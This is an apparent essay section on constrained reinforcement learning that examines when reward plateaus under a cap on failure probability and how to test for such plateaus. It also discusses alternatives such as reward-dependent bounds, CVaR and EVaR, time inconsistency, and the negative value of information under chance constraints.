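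When there are more risky steps, adding up their risks can rule out the best policy. In the 100-round game where a slow round earns 0.5, the best policy plays thirteen rounds fast. The planner adds the risks of those rounds to get 130%, so it rejects the policy even under a cap of 100% and plays only ten fast rounds.

Learned cost estimates can be much worse. Li and colleagues tested RLSF, which infers costs from feedback on an agent's behaviour. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, the learned cost averaged 89.5 when the true cost was 8.2. The agent earned a reward of 5.78, compared with 23.50 for an agent trained on the true costs. Kwon and colleagues' shield is also cautious, because it uses the highest of several cost predictions. They suggest that prediction errors, which were largest in HalfCheetah, explain the shield's low return there. In a test with budgets spread evenly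 from 0 to 5, the shielded HalfCheetah agent's cost averaged only 0.35.

Training cannot reach some policies because the network cannot represent them. Wagner and colleagues follow a common default in which the agent draws each action from a bell curve centered on one preferred action, with the same width in every state. Such a policy cannot choose randomly between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right without sometimes driving into it. As the limit on risk loosens, its reward can stay flat and then jump, as a deterministic agent's does. Choosing at random between saved policies removes these flat stretches.

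Finally, the researchers may have tested too few limits. In Li and colleagues' results, Walker2d's return rose by only 18 units when the cost limit was raised from 5 to 20, far less than the standard deviation of 142 between runs at the lower limit. A gain this small could reflect how close the two limits are rather than a plateau. Each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost, and an episode can last 1,000 steps, so the higher limit lets the robot speed in only 1.5% more of the steps in a full episode. The measured slope is about 1.2 units of return per unit of cost. If it stayed the same up to a cost of 1,000, the return would rise by about another 1,200 units, or 39%. The true slope could be zero or several times higher, so these two limits cannot show whether the return has reached a plateau.

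### How to test a plateau

The first check is to train an agent without a cap on failures and measure how often it fails. If its failure rate is within the cap, its policy is allowed, so an agent trained under the cap should earn at least as much reward. This check alone exposes the fault in Tessler and colleagues' Walker2d result.

If the uncapped agent fails more often than the cap allows, the cap may still not limit reward, because another policy may earn the same reward with fewer failures. Training again with a small penalty for failure helps check this, because the penalty removes pointless risks such as pressing the button after the last of the ten rounds.

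The uncapped agent must also be well trained. Two results show that it may not be:

- Tessler and colleagues' humanoid robot earned 617 with no penalty on torque and 1,152 with a fixed penalty of 0.1, while using almost the same torque.
- Li and colleagues trained a small language model on human judgements of helpfulness and harm. Training on reward alone gave a reward of 2.78, but two methods that also limited harm reached 4.05 and 4.22, with lower costs.

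A penalty or a limit cannot raise the best achievable reward, so in both cases the agent without one had not reached it. Li and colleagues note that helpfulness and harmlessness tend to occur together in their data, which may be why pressure to avoid harm also helped the model learn.

If the uncapped agent is weak, a cap can seem to have no effect when it does. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling. Ordinary PPO stayed within the cost limit even though nothing in its training enforced it, but SAC, another standard algorithm, exceeded it. The constrained version of PPO earned a reward of 2,719, while the constrained version of SAC earned 4,988. The PPO result was therefore far from the best possible, and ordinary PPO's low cost was poor evidence that the limit made no difference. Training uncapped agents with at least two algorithms is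 safer.

The next check compares realised risk with permitted risk, at this cap and at a looser one.

| Realised risk | Reward at a looser cap | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Below the cap | No higher | A plateau, or an algorithm that is stuck at both caps |
| Below the cap | Higher | Too much caution, or a policy that cannot randomise |
| At the cap | Higher | The cap binds, but training may also have fallen short |
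| At the cap | No higher | The saturation point, wasted risk or a stuck algorithm |
| Above the cap | Higher or not | No evidence about the best reward at this cap |

We can also plot reward against realised risk, draw straight lines between the measured points, and look for points that lie well below these lines.

An agent can use its whole allowance without using it well. Tomilin and colleagues tested many training settings and found that PPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed close to the limit under most of them, while its reward varied greatly. In a task where a robot pushes a block into a goal, PPO-Lagrangian and two related methods earned rewards between 25 and 34. Changing one setting, which controls how far a single update may move the policy and has nothing to do with safety, raised this to about 81.

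A third check is whether the multiplier settles at zero, as it should on a true plateau. A positive value suggests that the cap still binds, although it may also mean that the multiplier is still falling or that the cap is exactly at the saturation point. It is best to average the multiplier over the last part of training, and to convert it to the original units if the software rescales rewards or costs. This check does not work when the cap is zero.

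A positive multiplier also limits how much a looser cap can add. In the ten-round game, the multiplier is 4.28 at a cap of 30%, so raising the cap to 40% can add at most 0.43 to the best reward. If a newly trained agent at 40% earns 1.00 more than the agent at 30%, either the multiplier was wrong or the policy at 30% was at least 0.57 below the best reward for that cap.

If doubt remains, one can take a policy trained without a cap, or under a looser one, and continue training it under the tighter cap. If it then earns more than an agent trained from scratch, while keeping to the cap, the agent trained from scratch was stuck. Tomilin and colleagues tried this on the hardest versions of four tasks, using half the training steps without a cap and half with one. It worked for Walker2d on a path with many hazards, where agents trained from scratch had been too cautious and left part of their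 allowance unused. With a robot arm reaching for a target, all but one of the methods ended above the limit. Failure to improve is therefore weak evidence of a plateau, since the new agent may be stuck in a different way.

All of these comparisons need enough episodes. If an agent fails in a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ independent episodes, the standard error of that rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

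In the second maze of Brázdil and colleagues, the planner with no cap failed at a rate of 0.136 over 1,000 episodes. The standard error is 0.011, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.115 to 0.157, and the experiment cannot show whether a cap of 0.15 would be slack. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take about 117,500 episodes. For a cap of 1%, even a record with no failures is uninformative until it reaches about 300 episodes, because an agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing that many without failing.

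More episodes do not help if the training run was unlucky, so researchers also have to repeat the training. Tomilin and colleagues measured how uncertainty in the final reward and cost shrinks with more runs. On average, the 95% confidence interval was ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. In two tasks, three runs happened to agree closely and gave a narrower interval than twenty did. With three runs per limit, a sweep could easily show a flat line where the true reward rises by a fifth.

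## Is a fixed cap on failure a sound way to limit risk?

Even an agent that finds the best policy under its cap may behave in ways its designer dislikes. It may take large risks for small gains, treat a disaster like a minor accident, follow a plan that looks wrong midway, or earn less when it knows more. Each problem has at least a partial remedy, though the remedy is usually less simple than a fixed cap.

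### Large risks for small gains

An agent under a cap takes every risk that adds to its reward until it reaches the cap. In the ten-round game, raising the cap from 41.0% to 46.9% lets the agent play a sixth round fast, which adds 0.059 to its failure probability and only 0.063 to its reward return. A lower cap would prevent this, but it would also rule out equally large risks in problems where they bring much more reward.

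Ayton and Williams illustrate the difficulty with an underwater vehicle that looks for valuable samples in the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. Under a low cap, the vehicle stays far from obstacles even if the best samples are next to them. Under a high cap, it goes close to obstacles for samples that are only slightly better. They therefore let the permitted failure probability depend on the policy's own reward return:

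$$\Pr_\pi[\text{failure}] \le \Delta\big(J(\pi)\big).$$

The function $\Delta$ never decreases, because a more rewarding mission can justify more risk. It is also concave, so each additional unit of reward justifies at most as much extra risk as the previous unit.

Suppose the designer allows a failure probability of 10% for a return of 10, 25% for 11, 35% for 12 and 40% for 13, with straight lines between these points. A safe plan earns 10, and a risky plan fails 30% of the time. If the risky plan earns 10.5, the agent must reject it, because the bound at that return is 17.5%. If it earns 12, the agent may take it. A fixed cap of 30% would allow the risky plan in both cases. In the ten-round game, a deterministic agent under this bound plays four rounds fast. Playing five fast would give a return of 12.37, but the failure probability would be 41.0%, above the bound of 36.9% at that return.

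Because $\Delta$ is concave, choosing at random between two allowed policies is also allowed. The resulting risk is the average of the two policies' risks, and the bound at their average return is at least the average of their bounds. If the agent may randomise, the problem is still a linear program, with one constraint for each straight piece of $\Delta$.

Concavity also lets Ayton and Williams' planner, Vulcan, check each history separately, as it does under a fixed cap. For a safe history $h$ whose actions had a probability $P$ of causing a failure, the condition becomes

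$$\frac{P}{1-P} \le \Delta\big(f(h)\big),$$

where $f(h)$ is a score whose average over all histories is no greater than the policy's reward return. If failed histories count as zero, the left side averages to the policy's failure probability. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, so the right side averages to at most $\Delta(J(\pi))$.

Ayton and Williams score a history by adding up the average reward of each action in it, so that a single unlucky outcome matters less. If they used the reward that the history earned, one unlikely history with a low reward could violate its own bound and rule out a good action.

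A reward-dependent bound limits total risk but not how much extra risk the agent takes for a small gain in reward. Suppose one plan earns 12 with a 10% risk and another earns 12.1 with a 35% risk. The bound above allows both, so the agent picks the second and accepts 25 percentage points of extra risk for 0.1 units of reward. Ayton and Williams say that designers are unlikely to want such a trade, but their bound prevents it only if the second plan's risk exceeds the limit for its reward. A penalty for failure addresses the trade directly, because the agent then rejects any extra risk that adds less reward than the expected penalty.

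The designer also has to choose a whole curve instead of one number. The scale of the rewards matters too, because doubling every reward can loosen a reward-dependent bound, while it leaves the best policy under a fixed cap unchanged. Geibel and Wysotzki wanted a cap so that nobody had to weigh an explosion against a chemical plant's yield, but a designer who chooses $\Delta$ has to make that comparison.

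### Failures of different severity

A cap on the probability of failure ignores how bad each failure is. Suppose policy A loses 1 unit in 10% of episodes, while policy B loses 1 unit in 9% of episodes and 100 units in another 1%. Both satisfy a 10% cap, but B's average loss is almost eleven times as large.

One remedy is to limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes. Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, give a formula for it:

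$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(c) = \inf_{\zeta}\Big\{\zeta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c-\zeta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $c$ is the loss, and the best $\zeta$, called the value at risk, is a threshold that separates the worst episodes from the rest. A cap on the probability of a loss above some level limits the value at risk, so it does not depend on how far losses exceed that level. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the conditional value at risk is 1 for policy A and $1 + 10 \times 0.01 \times 99 = 10.9$ for policy B, so a limit of 2 on this measure would allow A and exclude B.

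Conditional value at risk is a coherent risk measure, which means that it has four properties:

- if one loss is never smaller than another, its risk is at least as high;
- adding a fixed loss raises the risk by the same amount;
- multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number;
- a blend of two losses is no riskier than the same blend of their separate risks.

A cap on failure can conflict with the last property. Suppose a robot carrying all of a day's parcels has a 6% chance of losing them. Splitting the load equally between two such robots, which fail independently, gives an 11.6% chance of losing something. A 10% cap on the chance of any loss would allow one robot but not two, even though splitting the load cuts the chance of losing everything from 6% to 0.36%. Splitting also lowers the conditional value at risk for the worst 10% of days from 60% of the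 parcels to 52%.

Ahmadi and colleagues also use the entropic value at risk, which gives extreme losses even more weight. It is calculated from an exponential average of the losses:

$$\text{EVaR}_\varepsilon(c) = \inf_{\zeta>0} \frac{1}{\zeta}\log\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\zeta c}]}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is still 1 for policy A but about 64 for policy B.

The best reward still plateaus under any of these measures, because it reaches its maximum once the limit allows a policy that would be optimal with no limit.

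But the rising part of the curve may have a different shape. Suppose every failure in the ten-round game causes a loss of 1, and the designer limits the conditional value at risk with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. This measure equals ten times the failure probability, up to a maximum of 1. As the limit rises from 0 towards 1, the permitted failure probability rises from 0 towards 10%, and the best reward rises from 10 towards 10.80. At a limit of 1, every policy is allowed because the measure can never exceed 1, so the best reward jumps to 12.43.

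The jump occurs even if the agent can randomise, because choosing between two policies at random can have a higher conditional value at risk than the average of the two policies' values. The fourth property of coherent measures does not prevent this, since it concerns losses shared within an episode, not a random choice between policies. The multiplier is also less useful here. At a limit of 0.5, the slope of the curve suggests that raising the limit to 1 would give a reward of at most 10.80.

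These limits also make the best policy harder to find. In *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) note that problems with coherent risk measures are generally not convex in the policy, except when the measure is expected total cost, and they settle for suboptimal policies. If there are only a few kinds of failure, it is simpler to cap each kind separately. A 10% cap on any loss and a 0.1% cap on losses of 100 would exclude policy B, and the problem would still be a linear program with a concave reward curve.

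### Plans that look wrong midway

Without constraints, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from any state that the plan reaches. Most planning methods rely on this property, which is called Bellman's principle. In 1996 Moshe Haviv gave an example in which the principle fails under a constraint, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses why.

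The example limits the average share of time spent in bad states to 12.5%. Half the time, the agent lands by chance in a region where it unavoidably spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, it chooses between a region that pays \$10 per step and one that pays \$20 but has bad states 10% of the time. Planning to choose the \$20 region would bring its average to $(20\% + 10\%)/2 = 15\%$, so it has to choose the \$10 region. An agent that started at this choice under the same limit could choose the \$20 region, because 10% is below 12.5%. The original agent therefore gives up half the reward available at this choice because of a region it can no longer enter.

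Chong and colleagues prove that the rest of the plan is still optimal under an adjusted limit, here 5%. The adjustment accounts for the bad time in the other branch, much as an agent updates its risk budget after each outcome. The multiplier stays the same in every state the plan can reach.

The adjusted limit can also be far too loose. In another of their examples, a person is allowed to be broke at most 30% of the time on average and has a small chance of winning the lottery. Without a win, the best allowed choice leaves the person broke 20% of the time, so part of the limit is unused. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan is to squander the money after a win, because a win is so unlikely that what happens afterwards hardly affects the average.

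Haviv proposed requiring the limit to hold on every possible path instead of on average. This would stop lottery winners from squandering their money. But in Haviv's own example, no policy would satisfy the limit, because half of the paths lead to the region where the agent spends 20% of its time in bad states. Chong and colleagues would therefore constrain only what the agent's decisions can affect. The agent could then choose the \$20 region, but it would spend 15% of its time in bad states on average, more than the original limit allowed.

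Geibel and Wysotzki, and Shen and colleagues, study a stricter kind of cap on failure, which must hold from every safe state, not just the starting one. Such a cap prevents the agent from taking a very large risk in a situation just because the situation is rare. But it can be impossible to meet. Suppose a rover has a 1% chance of skidding onto a slope from which every escape has a 50% risk of failure. The slope adds only 0.5 percentage points to the rover's total risk, but once the rover is there, no plan satisfies a 10% cap.

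A cap in every state does not fully restore Bellman's principle. Suppose a rover with a 10% cap reaches three ridges in a row, each with a 10% risk, and the first offers by far the most reward. The best plan is to cross the first ridge and go round the other two. A planner that started again at the second ridge could cross that one too and still stay within the cap from there on.

Changing the risk measure does not remove this inconsistency either. Ahmadi and colleagues use measures that are consistent over time. If two plans have the same costs up to some date and one is at least as good from then on, it is also at least as good at the start under these measures. Expected total cost already has this property, and a cap on failure is a limit on expected total cost. The inconsistency therefore comes from applying the same limit at different times. An operator who has promised a 10% failure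 rate over many missions has good reason to keep to the original plan. That reason is weaker for a single mission, because no other missions will balance out the risk it ends up taking.

### When information lowers reward

Suppose a risky act always earns a reward of 10 but causes a failure in 10% of possible worlds, while a safe act earns 4. The probability of failure is capped at 10%. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in may take the risky act, so it earns 10. Suppose instead that a free signal tells the agent which world it is in before it acts, and the cap applies to the failure probability after the signal. In 90% of worlds, the agent can still take the risky act. In the other 10%, the risky act would certainly fail, so a deterministic agent must take the safe one. Its average reward falls to $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 4 = 9.4$, so it would give up as much as 0.6 in reward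 to avoid the signal.

*Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example of this effect in which partial information has negative value and perfect information has an even lower value. The same happens here if a signal detects only half of the bad worlds. When the signal gives no warning, the failure probability is $0.05/0.95$, or 5.3%, so the agent is allowed to take the risky act. With this signal, it earns 9.7 on average, more than with the perfect signal but less than with none.

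The information also lowers the agent's failure probability from 10% to 5% with the partial signal and to zero with the perfect one, but the reward does not include this benefit. If the operator's loss from each failure is more than 6, both signals are worth having.

Free information normally cannot hurt an agent that can ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that information can have a negative value for an agent that knows only a range of possible probabilities and has to act on the information. A cap applied after the signal has a similar effect, because the agent cannot ignore a warning and take the risky act.

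Applying the cap before the signal removes the loss. The agent then has to keep its failure probability, averaged over all signals, below the cap, so it can still use any plan that the cap allowed without the signal. The table gives the best reward for an agent that may randomise.

| Cap | No signal | Perfect signal, cap applied before it | Perfect signal, cap applied after it |
|---|---|---|---|
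| 0 | 4.00 | 9.40 | 9.40 |
| 5% | 7.00 | 9.70 | 9.43 |
| 10% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.46 |
| 50% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.70 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Under tight caps, the signal raises reward whether the cap applies before or after it. But when the cap applies after the signal, the signal lowers reward for every cap between about 9.1% and 100%. Reward also stops rising at a cap of 100% instead of 10%, because in a bad world the agent can take the risky act only as often as the cap allows.

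If a 10% cap is applied before the agent sees the signal, the agent takes the risky act even after learning that it will certainly cause a failure. The plan satisfies the cap only because the act would have been safe in other possible worlds, just as the lottery winner is allowed to squander money because most people do not win. In this example, the designer has to choose between an agent that can lose reward by learning more and one that knowingly causes a failure.

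Blau's example started a long dispute. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had introduced chance-constrained programming, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975) that Blau had hinted at broader objections without developing them. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), Hogan, Morris and Thompson called the method seriously deficient for modelling and found little evidence that people applied it with the necessary care. Charnes and Cooper answered that the three had analysed their own simple example incorrectly. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984), Hogan and colleagues called this issue tangential and stood by their conclusions.

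A later exchange was about whether a utility function, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is, could replace the cap. Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) studied the value of information with a utility function under which information behaves normally. Irving LaValle's *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) objected that this function defines a different problem from the capped one, so it does not refute Blau's example. Jagannathan's *Response* (1987) gave a counterexample to LaValle's claim that the utility function had to be linear, and argued that the earlier results were valid.

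A penalty for failure shows why LaValle's distinction matters. Information never lowers the agent's reward after subtracting the penalty, so the problem with information disappears. But raising the penalty moves the failure probability in jumps, as in the ten-round game, so a penalty doesn't control that probability directly and cannot replace a 5% cap.

Climate economists face a similar choice. They can fix a temperature target and find the cheapest way to meet it, or weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. The University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) describes a proposal by Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz to combine the two approaches rather than rely on a single damage estimate or a single target.
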